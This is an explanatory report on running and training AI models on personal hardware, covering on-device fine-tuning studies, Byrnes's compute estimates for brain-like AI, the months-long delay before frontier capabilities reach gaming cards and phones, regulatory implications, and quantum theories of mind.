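*Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (Song and Tang, Apple) describes fine-tuning models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights on an iPhone 15 Pro Max using less than 1 GB of memory. The weights of the largest model would fill 2 GB even at 4 bits, so the phone presumably fetched them from storage a piece at a time. In *Memory-Efficient Structured Backpropagation for On-Device LLM Fine-Tuning*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) reduced memory use further by working out LoRA's backward pass by hand. Their software recalculates the few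 numbers in the middle of each LoRA add-on instead of storing them. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open-weight model with half a billion weights, this reduced peak memory from the 361 MB that Apple's method needed to 136 MB. The average saving across models of up to 3 billion weights was 49%, and the gradients were mathematically identical.

A more drastic option is to skip the backward pass. The software nudges all the trainable weights in a random direction, runs the model and measures the error. It then moves the weights in that direction if the error fell, or in the opposite direction if it rose. This takes little more memory than inference, but Song and Tang say it needs 10 to 100 times as many steps as backpropagation.

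To find out why, Park and colleagues compared the direction of these estimates with the true gradient. The similarity was 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Chance alone would give about that result, because with *n* weights to adjust, a random direction typically has a similarity of around 1/√*n* to any other, which is 0.001 for a million weights. Each step therefore goes almost entirely in directions that don't help.

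These results make it much harder to argue that phones lack the memory for fine-tuning. But using less memory doesn't make the model learn any better. Park and colleagues' method computes the same gradients as ordinary training, so a model fine-tuned with it on a phone can still lose old skills as it learns new ones.

### A day of training on a phone

Geng and colleagues measured the resources that training uses on phones people can buy. Their software trains LoRA add-ons or whole models. To save memory, it uses activation checkpointing, calculates the attention table one row at a time, splits each batch of examples into smaller ones, and moves weights it isn't using to storage. On two Huawei phones with 8 GB of memory, several models that ran out of memory without these measures finished training with them.

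The main tests used an iQOO 15, a top-end phone with 16 GB of memory. The team trained LoRA add-ons on multiple-choice questions and repeated the training on a server for comparison. MMLU is an exam covering dozens of subjects, and ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Model and test | Time on the phone | Peak memory | Reported energy | Accuracy on the phone, before and after | Accuracy on the server, before and after |
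|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights, ARC-Challenge | 8 hours | 2.9 GB | 6 Wh | 35.8%, 38.8% | 38.1%, 38.8% |
| The same model, ARC-Easy | 16 hours | 2.9 GB | 13 Wh | 67.7%, 71.1% | 69.8%, 71.4% |
| The same model, MMLU | 26 hours | 2.9 GB | 21 Wh | 44.3%, 47.4% | 45.9%, 47.5% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights, ARC-Easy | 77 hours | 9.0 GB | 55 Wh | 50.0%, 75.0% | 72.5%, 77.9% |
| The same model, MMLU | 143 hours | 8.2 GB | 122 Wh | 24.6%, 27.5% | 24.7%, 27.6% |

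Training on the phone gave results close to the server's in every case, so the training works. The gains were mostly small. After six days of training, Gemma scored only slightly above the roughly 25% that guessing gets on MMLU. Its 25-point gain on ARC-Easy probably comes from how the phone version was set up at the start rather than from learning more science, since the same model started at 72.5% on the server.

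The energy figures are probably too low. They imply that the phone used less than 1 watt while training, but another phone used 1.6 watts just to generate text. The software takes its figures from a file of typical power values that comes with Android, instead of measuring the current. On one of the Huawei phones, the battery fell below 60% after about four hours. If it was full at the start, it would have run out after about ten hours at that rate.

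The software is slow because it doesn't yet use the phone's AI processor. One training step with the Qwen model, on 8 examples of up to 128 tokens each, took 107 seconds, or about 10 tokens a second. The older approach, running standard training software inside an emulator on the phone, took 489 seconds a step.

Even 10 tokens a second may be fast enough for one owner. At that speed, a phone could train on 20,000 words, about as much as a child hears in a day, in roughly 45 minutes. A model with 3 billion weights would take six times as long, or four and a half hours, which still fits into a night's charging. So a phone could plausibly train on everything its owner said or wrote that day, though the training might not improve the model.

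### What the phones learned

Geng and colleagues also tried this with 28 students, whose smartwatches recorded their steps, calories, walking distance, heart rate and sleep for three months. Each student's phone turned the records into 8,000 questions and answers by filling in templates, and used them at night to train an add-on for the Qwen model. The raw records never left the phone. Afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored the students' models higher than the original model in all five categories of questions about their health, with the clearest improvement in adjusting goals and recommending plans.

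This is useful personalisation, and the model does learn in use, though in nightly batches. It doesn't show learning from few examples, because 8,000 questions and answers is a lot of practice for such a narrow subject. The phone could produce that many only because somebody had designed the templates in advance and used GPT-5.5 to write them. Teaching the assistant something else, such as how a student's department books rooms, would require new templates. Better answers about sleep also don't show whether the model got worse at anything else.

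For a personal assistant, the most important comparison is between training a model on the user's data and having it look that data up in stored records. A model could look up last week's sleep data in the phone's records and add it to its input, which would take no training and would never be a day out of date. The health trial compared trained models with the untrained one, so it does not show whether training works better than looking up the records.

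A phone can teach a model a single fact without thousands of examples. In knowledge editing, software finds the small part of a model that produces a particular answer and changes only that part. *MobiEdit* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this on ordinary phones with two models of 3 billion weights. It skips the backward pass and estimates gradients from forward passes, which lets the phone use its efficient AI processor. It also stops editing as soon as the model gives the new answer, and reuses calculations that stay the same from one step to the next. It used 7.1 times less memory, 15.8 times less energy and 3.4 times less time than earlier editing methods.

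Such poor estimates are good enough here, probably because an edit adjusts far fewer numbers. If it changes 2,000 numbers instead of a million, a random direction matches the true gradient about 22 times better.

MobiEdit comes closer than the health trial to learning like a colleague who remembers a correction after hearing it once. But inserting a fact is different from learning a skill. An owner could use MobiEdit to correct the model about her manager's name. Teaching the model to judge which expense claims her manager will reject would mean changing many answers at once, including answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

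*K-Merge*, by Bohdal and Ozay at Samsung, describes a way for a phone to keep earlier skills as it adds new ones. In its scenario, a phone downloads LoRA add-ons over several months, each for a different task, but has room for only a few. When the space runs out, the phone finds the stored add-on most similar to the new one and merges the two by averaging their weights. An add-on that already combines several tasks counts for more in the average, so that the new one doesn't dilute it. With room for eight add-ons, the merged versions kept 80–90% of the performance of separate ones. Merging needs no training data and very little computation.

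K-Merge deals with forgetting, but the phone doesn't learn anything from its owner, because somebody else trained every add-on before the phone downloaded it. K-Merge could be useful in an assistant that also trained its own add-ons, such as one for each of its owner's projects.

In each of these experiments, a person had already decided what the model should learn and put it into a form the model could train on, so none of them shows a phone working out an unfamiliar task.

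### Could one gaming card train a human-level AI from scratch?

Byrnes thinks one gaming card could run a human-level AI, and he guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that one card could also train it from random weights. He means a future system that learns the way the cortex does, not a language model.

Byrnes's reasoning comes from *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. A newborn takes about 20 years to become a competent engineer, and the brain runs the whole time. Raising an engineer therefore takes about 20 times as much computing as one year of the engineer's work. For AI systems like today's, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky put the same ratio at several hundred million. If Byrnes's ratio applied to a brain-like AI, any machine that could run one at human speed could also train one in 20 years.

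At his cautious figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second, 20 years comes to about 6 × 10²² operations. The RTX 4090, the card he had in mind, would take 24 years to perform them in ordinary arithmetic.

In *Foom & Doom 1* he gives a smaller number, saying that the new kind of AI will need a thousandth of the computing that language models were using for training in 2022. A footnote shows that he was thinking of GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. An RTX 4090 would take 7.6 years to do a thousandth of that. If the 2022 models had used 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, an eighth as much, the card would take about one year. The table compares these estimates with a higher one from a commenter on the essay.

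| Computing needed for training | Operations | One RTX 4090 | One RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years at 10¹² a second, the top of Byrnes's direct estimate for the brain | 6 × 10²⁰ | 3 months | 2 months |
| A thousandth of GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² | 7.6 years | 6 years |
| 20 years at 10¹⁴ a second, his cautious limit | 6 × 10²² | 24 years | 19 years |
| A commenter's estimate for a human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | 115 years | 91 years |
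| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 7,600 years | 6,000 years |

In another footnote, Byrnes says that training on a single gaming card might take "many months", which is much less than 7.6 years. The two figures agree if the training can use the card's special circuits for 8-bit numbers, which are eight times as fast. At their peak speed, an RTX 4090 would do 2 × 10²² operations in just under a year. This is a best case, because real training never keeps a card at its peak. The estimate also falls to months if we use the top row of the table, which depends on Byrnes's unexplained reduction by a factor of 100.

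In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100 data-centre cards instead, and training from "birth" to adult level to take a couple of weeks. This assumes that the AI can learn at least 100 times as fast as a person, partly because many copies can have different experiences at the same time and pool what they learn. Ten H100s, each running at its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take 23 days to perform 2 × 10²² operations, which roughly matches his estimate. But that is hardware for a small laboratory, not a personal device. A single card that can only just run one brain-like system at human speed has no capacity left to run copies.

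### The objections

Memory is the biggest problem for the single card. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* started from the brain's 100 trillion synapses and assumed, generously, that an AI could manage with a hundredth as many weights. He also assumed that training would work at 2 bits per weight and that no memory would be needed for gradients, activations or optimizer state. The weights would still take up 250 GB, almost eight times the memory of an RTX 5090. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, training would need 16 TB, the memory of 500 cards. Jacob Cannell had earlier told Byrnes that training would need about 1,000 graphics cards, also because of memory.

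Byrnes rejects counting synapses, and a method that learns the way the brain does might not use backpropagation, in which case the rule of 16 bytes per weight wouldn't apply. But his 2024 corrections, which allow for 100 GB of knowledge and for spare capacity during learning, make training on one card less likely than running a finished model on one.

Another commenter accepted that a gaming card might eventually be enough, but expected data centres to get there first because new methods usually start out inefficient. He thought the first version of a brain-like AI might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime, and that closing that gap would take years of research. He expected somebody with a much bigger cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Someone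 else argued that evolution improves things in small steps that each have to be useful. If the brain's method evolved that way, partial versions of it should also work, only less well, and people with a lot of hardware could use those first.

Byrnes replied that partial versions won't do anything language models can't already do, so few people will pay to run them on a large scale, and that in the meantime researchers working with toy models will make the method efficient, as some are already trying to do. For the owner of a gaming PC, the disagreement matters mainly because it affects how long she should expect to wait after the first such system appears.

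A third objection, from one commenter, is that even a perfect copy of the brain's learning method would need something like the 5 to 15 years children spend learning from adults who correct them. Byrnes thinks this part is easy. He would give the system a simulated world where it could stack blocks, and free access to the internet, "especially YouTube". He says that curious people teach themselves from libraries, and that deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them invented one. The commenter replied that even brilliant people who skipped school grew up among adults, books and other people's inventions, and that he knew of no brilliant feral children. An AI with internet access would have the books and the inventions, but it is harder to say whether it could learn without the adults.

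A human lifetime may also be the wrong amount of training to count. The commenter who estimated 3 × 10²³ operations for a lifetime said that this much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. Another commenter questioned starting from one lifetime, because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years shaping the brain that a baby is born with. They agreed to give some weight to both the lifetime and evolution as starting points. Byrnes thinks the cortex starts out more or less random and the genome is too small to hold much knowledge, which favours the lifetime figure. If he is wrong, a machine that starts from random weights has far more to learn than a baby does, and one card could not train it in any number of years.

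Byrnes doubts that the ratio of 20 matters much in practice. If only a few companies could afford to train such a system, he expects its weights to leak onto the internet eventually, and people could then fine-tune it with far less computing than the original training. A device owner who wanted an assistant would have even less reason to start from random weights, since she could use a model whose first 20 years of training had already been done in someone else's data centre.

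## How long data-centre capabilities take to reach personal hardware

Someone who starts from a model trained in a data centre has to wait for a good enough one to fit on their own device. This consumer delay is the time between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and appearing in a model that fits a given personal device. Measured by test scores, the delay has been roughly 6 to 12 months for the best gaming graphics card. For phones, it has ranged from 11 months to almost two years, depending on the test.

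The delay applies to a fixed level of ability, and the frontier keeps moving in the meantime.

### How Epoch AI measured the delay

For its August 2025 estimate, Epoch AI first worked out how large a model a gaming card can hold. It assumed 4-bit weights (about 0.54 bytes each in practice), an input of about 8,000 tokens, and 2 GB for other software. On those assumptions, an RTX 4090 can hold about 27 billion weights and an RTX 5090 about 40 billion.

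The researchers then compared the best open models under these limits with the best models of any size on four measures: GPQA Diamond, a science test; MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects; Artificial Analysis's composite index; and LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For each measure, they drew one straight line through the small models' scores over time and another through the frontier models' scores. The delay was the average number of months between the lines.

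The delay was 6.3 months on the index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena. The agreement among the first three figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the index includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The delay was longest on LM Arena, the only measure based on people's preferences, which is some reason to think that exam scores make small models look better than they are in use.

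Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 is a typical case. It came out in late July 2025 and scored 53 on the index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024, so the delay was just under eight months. The small model still scored slightly lower than o1 on both exams, with 71% against 75% on GPQA Diamond and 81% against 84% on MMLU-Pro.

The same data include a model small enough for a phone, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, from August 2025. Its 4.2 billion weights take up about 2.3 GB. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, just above the 60% that OpenAI's o1-mini had scored almost 11 months earlier. On MMLU-Pro it scored only 52%, below the 70% that Claude 3 Opus had scored in February 2024, so the delay on that exam was at least 17 months. The delay could be longer, because Epoch AI lists no MMLU-Pro score for the older GPT-4.

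A larger version of Hunyuan, with 7.5 billion weights, scored slightly lower than the smaller one on GPQA Diamond, at 60%, but higher on MMLU-Pro, at 58%. This may be because MMLU-Pro depends more on how many facts a model has stored, and a phone has little room to store them.

### Measurements from 2026

As of late October 2026, Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, included no newer study of gaming cards, but scores published since the earlier study allow a rough update.

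Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 at its "low" setting, in which GPT-5 reasons less before answering. Gemma 4 came out in April 2026, about eight months after GPT-5.

In August, Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point below GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion weights (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, according to the calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). GPT-5.4 was released in March, so Qwen3.8 27B was a little over five months behind it. The true delay may be longer, because an earlier frontier model may already have reached Qwen's slightly lower score.

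The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from dozens of tests, gives a longer delay of 10 to 12 months. In Epoch AI's table, the hosted version of a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion weights scored 144.9 in February 2026. That is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 142.0 a year earlier, and OpenAI's o3, which scored 147.3 in April 2025. The margin of error on Qwen's score, 141 to 151, could change this estimate by several months either way.

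| Device | Small model | Frontier model it roughly matched | Measure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card | Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, July 2025 | o1, December 2024 | Artificial Analysis index | 8 months |
| Gaming card | Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, February 2026 | Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, early 2025 | ECI | 10–12 months |
| Gaming card | Gemma 4 31B, April 2026 | GPT-5 (low), August 2025 | Artificial Analysis index | 8 months |
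| Gaming card | Qwen3.8 27B, August 2026 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | At least 5 months |
| Phone | Hunyuan 4B, August 2025 | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPQA Diamond | 11 months |
| Phone | Hunyuan 4B, August 2025 | Older than Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | MMLU-Pro | At least 17 months |
| Phone | Gemma 4 E4B, April 2026 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | HumanEval | 23 months |

The last row comes from Tunguz, an investor who writes a technology blog. HumanEval is a set of short programming exercises, so a model that matches GPT-4o on it may not match GPT-4o as an assistant.

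Phone-sized models also seem to be improving more slowly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the best model with fewer than 4 billion weights a score of 15, and the next best scored 11. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* still ranked Qwen3 4B 2507, from July 2025, fourth in its size class more than a year later.

Models slightly too large for most phones have done better. K2 Horizon 7B scores 263 on a newer scale in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, ahead of Gemma 4 31B at 254. If Gemma is about as good as GPT-5 at its low setting, a model with 7 billion weights had reached that level by November 2026, about 15 months after GPT-5 came out. K2 Horizon's weights would take up about 3.8 GB at 4 bits, leaving almost no room for anything else on a phone with 4 GB free.

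### The two parts of the delay

Before people can run a capability at home, someone has to release an open-weight model that has it, and someone has to make such a model small. Epoch AI measured the first delay in May 2026. It found that since January the best open-weight models of any size had been an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI, behind the best closed ones. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap had widened slightly.

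The ECI table shows both parts of the delay in one case. A little over three months after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Alibaba released an open-weight Qwen3 model that scored 145.8, but it has 235 billion weights, which fill about 118 GB at 4 bits each. The Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion weights reached nearly the same score seven months after that, so the step to a smaller model took about twice as long as the step to an open one.

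Increases in device memory have helped, but not much. Moving from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 raised Epoch AI's size limit from about 27 to 40 billion weights. The models that laptops can run have improved a lot without any extra memory. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares the best open models that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. The best score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. By then a model that needed only 15 GB scored 46.

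Distillation accounts for some of the largest jumps. In September 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond and 26 on the Artificial Analysis index. Four months later, a version with the same number of weights, which DeepSeek had trained on the answers of its much larger R1 model, scored 62% and 41. As soon as a large model can do something, its answers can be used to train small ones, which helps explain why small models follow large ones fairly closely.

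### How fast training methods are improving

Developers also keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. To measure this, researchers need to compare models from different years, which have often not taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a single scale with this formula:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the test))

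σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0% to 100%, and the slope describes how quickly scores on a test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit more capable should score 73%. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The ECI is the fitted capability, rescaled.

Based on this scale and the computation used to train each model, Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. Other estimates vary widely.

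| Estimate | What falls each year, at the same level of ability | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's review of 2025 | Cost of developing a model | 3 times |
| Epoch AI, from the single scale | Computing used in training | 6 times |
| The "densing law" | Number of weights | About 11 times |
| Tunguz, on HumanEval | Number of weights | About 24 times |

The first figure comes from Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). The densing law comes from a study of 51 open models on five tests, in which the number of weights needed for a given score halved about every three and a half months. Tunguz's figure assumes a size for GPT-4o because OpenAI has never published it. The figure also rests on one test that developers have had years to prepare for.

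The first two estimates measure the computing a developer needs for training, but a device owner cares about the number of weights. That number can fall faster than training computing because developers can train a smaller model on more text. Training half as many weights on twice as many tokens takes the same amount of computing. According to Epoch AI, the amount of training data per weight in open models has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, and recent models use 20 times as much as would give the best results for the computing used in training. Developers accept this inefficiency to get a model that takes less computing to run. They can't keep increasing the ratio of data to weights at that rate unless they keep finding more useful text.

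### A forecast for a 32 GB card

In *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), a talk at an engineering conference, Ahmad Osman predicted that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, about 18 months later. This would be a new model with roughly a nineteenth as many weights, since GLM-5.2's weights fill about 375 GB at 4 bits and wouldn't fit on the card.

The densing law gives a similar date. Going from 750 billion weights to 40 billion takes a little over four halvings, or about 15 months. By this rule, Osman's estimate is conservative, as he said.

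Osman never said which test would count, so we can't tell whether his forecast was right, though in one sense it has almost come true already. Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on the card, came within a point of GLM-5.2 about two months after GLM-5.2 appeared. Osman also said that his earlier prediction about Claude Opus 4.5 and a workstation card had come true within months, but again he named no test. He runs these models every day and his company helps people run AI on their own machines, so his forecast is best treated as an informed guess from someone who wants more people to do this.

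### Reasons the delay might not hold

Extending these trends very far produces impossible results. On LM Arena, Epoch AI found that small models were gaining 125 points a year and frontier models 80. In August 2025, the best small model in its data was 79 points behind GPT-5. At those rates, small models would overtake the frontier in less than two years, which can't happen, since a small model that beat all the others would itself be the frontier model. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes its result as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a test score can't keep doubling. It projects a score of about 75 for May 2027, whereas its doubling time would give 102.

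Models run at home are also likely to be slightly worse than their published scores suggest. Artificial Analysis tests models at full precision on servers, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates that a 4-bit copy scores 1 to 3 points lower. Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 beat o1 by one point, so a 4-bit copy on a gaming card may not have beaten it.

Delays also tend to be longer on more specialised tests. Open models of any size were four months behind overall, but Epoch AI put them 6 to 7 months behind in cyber skills and about 7 months behind at reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture. This may be because developers have had less reason to tune their models to such tests. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, criticises the standard coding tests for giving every model the same simple tools and a fixed budget of tokens, while people use models inside programs such as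 Claude Code, which some models were trained to work with. A delay measured on such tests may not match the delay a programmer notices.

Knowledge is the clearest area where small models still lag. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test rewards correct facts and penalises made-up ones. GPT-5 scored −10 at both its medium and low settings. Qwen3.5 27B, which matched GPT-5 (medium) on the overall index, scored −42, and Gemma 4 31B scored −45. A larger Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion weights, scored −30. Artificial Analysis says longer reasoning can't close this gap. The small models made up for it on other tests. For example, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on tasks that require using tools, compared with 46 for GPT-5 (medium).

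An assistant can get around this to some extent by looking up facts on the internet or in its owner's files. It would still have to recognise when it didn't know something, and a low score on this test partly reflects failing to do that.

Small models also reach high scores by writing a lot before they answer. Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the index and wrote 98 million tokens while taking the tests. With its reasoning turned off, it wrote 25 million and scored 37. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that this newer model takes an average of 28.8 minutes per task on a newer and harder version of the index, on servers where it writes 64 tokens a second. A gaming card might match that speed. A MacBook Pro with an M6 chip could write at most 12 or 13 tokens a second with this model, so the same task would take about two and a half hours if writing took up all the time.

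Long answers need memory too. Epoch AI calculated its size limit for 8,000 tokens, but notes that reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens in a single answer. The record of those tokens would take about 15 GB instead of 7, reducing the largest model an RTX 5090 can hold from 40 billion weights to about 25 billion, unless the model used one of the designs that shrink the record.

This delay may not matter for much everyday use. Tunguz cites a measurement in which local models matched cloud models on 71.3% of queries in 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023. Cloud models were still needed for long chains of reasoning and the hardest technical subjects.

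The delay also depends on companies continuing to give their models away. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes how Alibaba withheld its most capable models from January 2025, releasing only smaller ones, until it changed course in August 2026. Another company could do the reverse and start withholding its best models. Owners of gaming PCs are fairly well protected against this because they can only run small models, which Alibaba kept releasing throughout. Several other companies also publish good models of that size. But if companies stopped releasing large models, or prevented others from training on those models' answers, small models would probably improve more slowly.

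All of these delays are for abilities that a finished model already has when someone downloads it. No frontier model yet learns during use the way a person does, so there is no precedent for estimating how long human-like learning would take to reach personal devices. Distillation might not help much, because a small model could copy a good learner's answers without learning well itself.

The delay for such an ability could be longer than a year, because a device would need memory for learning as well as for running the model. It could also be close to zero, because the largest model Google's team converted to Hope had only 8 billion weights. A new way of learning might therefore work on a gaming PC as soon as its inventors publish it.

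### What a short delay means for regulation

Governments can regulate powerful AI through data centres because there are few of them, and their heavy electricity use and huge chip orders make them hard to hide. Gaming PCs are harder to regulate because they are spread among many owners. By early 2023, about 130,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards had been sold, apparently mostly to individuals.

Epoch AI concludes that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, and that this complicates regulation. When a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can refuse dangerous requests, close a customer's account, or withdraw the model, but it loses these controls over a copy running on someone's PC.

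Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion from his estimate that one gaming card could run a human-level AI. He finds the hope that monitoring and regulation will prevent anyone from building a dangerous one more plausible if such a system needs thousands of data-centre cards than if it needs one gaming PC. He also rejects the argument that it would be safer to invent such systems early, while there are still few chips to run them on, because there are already far too many chips if one gaming card is enough.

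Larger actors have a lead, and the usual reply is that they will keep it. If a gaming PC can run a human-level AI, a data centre can run a much smarter one, or thousands of copies, and use them to protect everyone else. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the index in July 2026, nine points more than GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, while the top gaming card's memory grew by a third from one generation to the next.

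Byrnes answers that for some dangers, data centres' lead over personal hardware doesn't matter. An AI that could help someone start a pandemic could still do so if a data centre had a smarter one. The people who own the better systems might also fail to use them for protection. He compares this to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous and which governments still haven't banned, though they have plenty of capable people.

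A recent case in computer security supports part of his argument. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the fix becomes public before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A better model in a data centre might have found the flaws first, but that wouldn't help someone whose browser had not yet updated. So far, there is no sign of widespread harm to the public. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of American adults affected by cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5, though such polls would probably miss a small number of serious attacks.

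Rules for data centres would still cover the training of large models, including those whose answers developers use to train small ones. These rules could require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing its weights. If a test found one, the consumer delay would give software makers and health authorities some months to prepare before a model with that ability could run on gaming PCs, and perhaps a year or more before one could run on phones.

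## Whether human-like intelligence depends on quantum effects

The hardware estimates so far assume that ordinary chips, with the right program, could do what a brain does. Some physicists, philosophers and company executives doubt it, because they think human intelligence relies on quantum effects. The argument has four steps:

1. The brain uses quantum effects.
2. Those effects do some of the work of thinking or learning.
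3. No ordinary computer can do the same work at a usable cost.
4. Human-like AI therefore needs a quantum computer.

The brain uses quantum effects in the sense that all chemistry depends on quantum mechanics, but so does every transistor in a phone. The argument depends on a rarer effect, a superposition (a combination of two states at once) that lasts long enough to affect what a neuron does. Quantum computers calculate with superpositions of their basic unit, the qubit, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Qubits can also be entangled, meaning their measured values are linked in ways that can't be explained by describing each qubit separately.

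In 2020 Peter Chapman, then head of the quantum computer maker IonQ, said "it's likely Strong AI isn't classical, it's quantum mechanical as well", according to The Quantum Insider's *IonQ CEO*. By strong AI he meant AI that learns and understands as people do. He argued that the brain is electrochemical and that ordinary computers couldn't simulate its chemistry even after a million years of progress. In AI Time Journal's *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Quantum Computing* (2022), Ryan Welsh, the head of the language-software company Kyndi, called quantum computing "necessary" for artificial general intelligence. He said an ordinary computer querying a large enough store of knowledge wouldn't return an answer before the heat death of the universe.

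Chapman was selling quantum computers. Welsh was promoting mathematics borrowed from quantum theory as a way to improve language software, but that mathematics can run on an ordinary computer. Neither identified a step in human thinking that depends on a quantum state. Chapman's argument also assumes that a machine has to simulate the brain's chemistry, but it may only need to produce the same results.

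### Penrose's argument from mathematics

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has a more serious argument, based on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Suppose a program prints only true statements about whole numbers. Gödel showed how to use the program's rules to construct a statement that amounts to "this program never prints this statement". If the program printed it, the statement would be false, so the program never prints it and the statement is true.

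Penrose applied this to mathematicians. Suppose a program could print every statement that a mathematician can recognise as true. She could construct the program's Gödel statement and see that it is true, but the program could never print it. Penrose concluded that no program captures her understanding, and that her brain must therefore do something that no computation can.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that she knows the program never prints anything false. A program that matched her abilities might be far too complicated for her to check, and she makes mistakes herself. A program can also follow Gödel's reasoning and prove that the statement is true if its own rules are consistent. It can't prove that they are consistent, but a person probably can't prove that her own reasoning is consistent either.

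*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) explains that Penrose looked to the collapse of a superposition, when a combination of states becomes a single state, for the missing ingredient. According to FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he still held in 2024 that consciousness goes beyond computable physics.

### Quantum states in microtubules

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that these collapses happen in microtubules, hollow tubes about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. A microtubule's wall consists of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. In their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), each tubulin can be in a superposition of two states. Many tubulins join one large superposition, gravity eventually makes it collapse, and each collapse is a moment of conscious experience. The time this takes is:

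*t* = *ħ* ÷ *E*

Here *ħ* is a constant of quantum physics and *E* is the gravitational energy of separating the two arrangements of matter. *E* grows with the number of tubulins, so larger superpositions collapse sooner. Penrose and Hameroff first chose a collapse time of 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second. Collapse in that time requires about 20 billion tubulins. Since 2014 they have also used a time of 10⁻⁷ seconds. A quantum state is more likely to survive for this shorter time, but by Ma and Wang's figures it would have to include 10¹⁵ tubulins, as many as 10 million neurons contain.

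The main problem is that a superposition would have to survive in the brain, which is warm and wet. A superposition lasts only until an interaction with its surroundings leaves a trace of which state it is in, and a collision with one water molecule can be enough. Physicists call this loss decoherence. Engineers protect qubits from it by isolating them, often at very low temperatures.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long quantum superpositions would last in the brain. About a million sodium ions cross a neuron's membrane when it fires, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions in two places at once. For a single ion, the superposition would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. For a million ions, it would last only 10⁻²⁰ seconds, because an interaction between any one of them and its surroundings can end it.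 For an electrical disturbance travelling along a microtubule, he calculated 10⁻¹³ seconds. Events in the brain take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times as long as any of these superpositions.

Tegmark also argued that consciousness couldn't be quantum even if the brain had some undiscovered, longer-lasting quantum process, because the process would decohere as soon as it interacted with neurons. This argument doesn't rule out a quantum calculation that finishes before that interaction, just as a quantum computer finishes its quantum calculation before passing the result to ordinary electronics.

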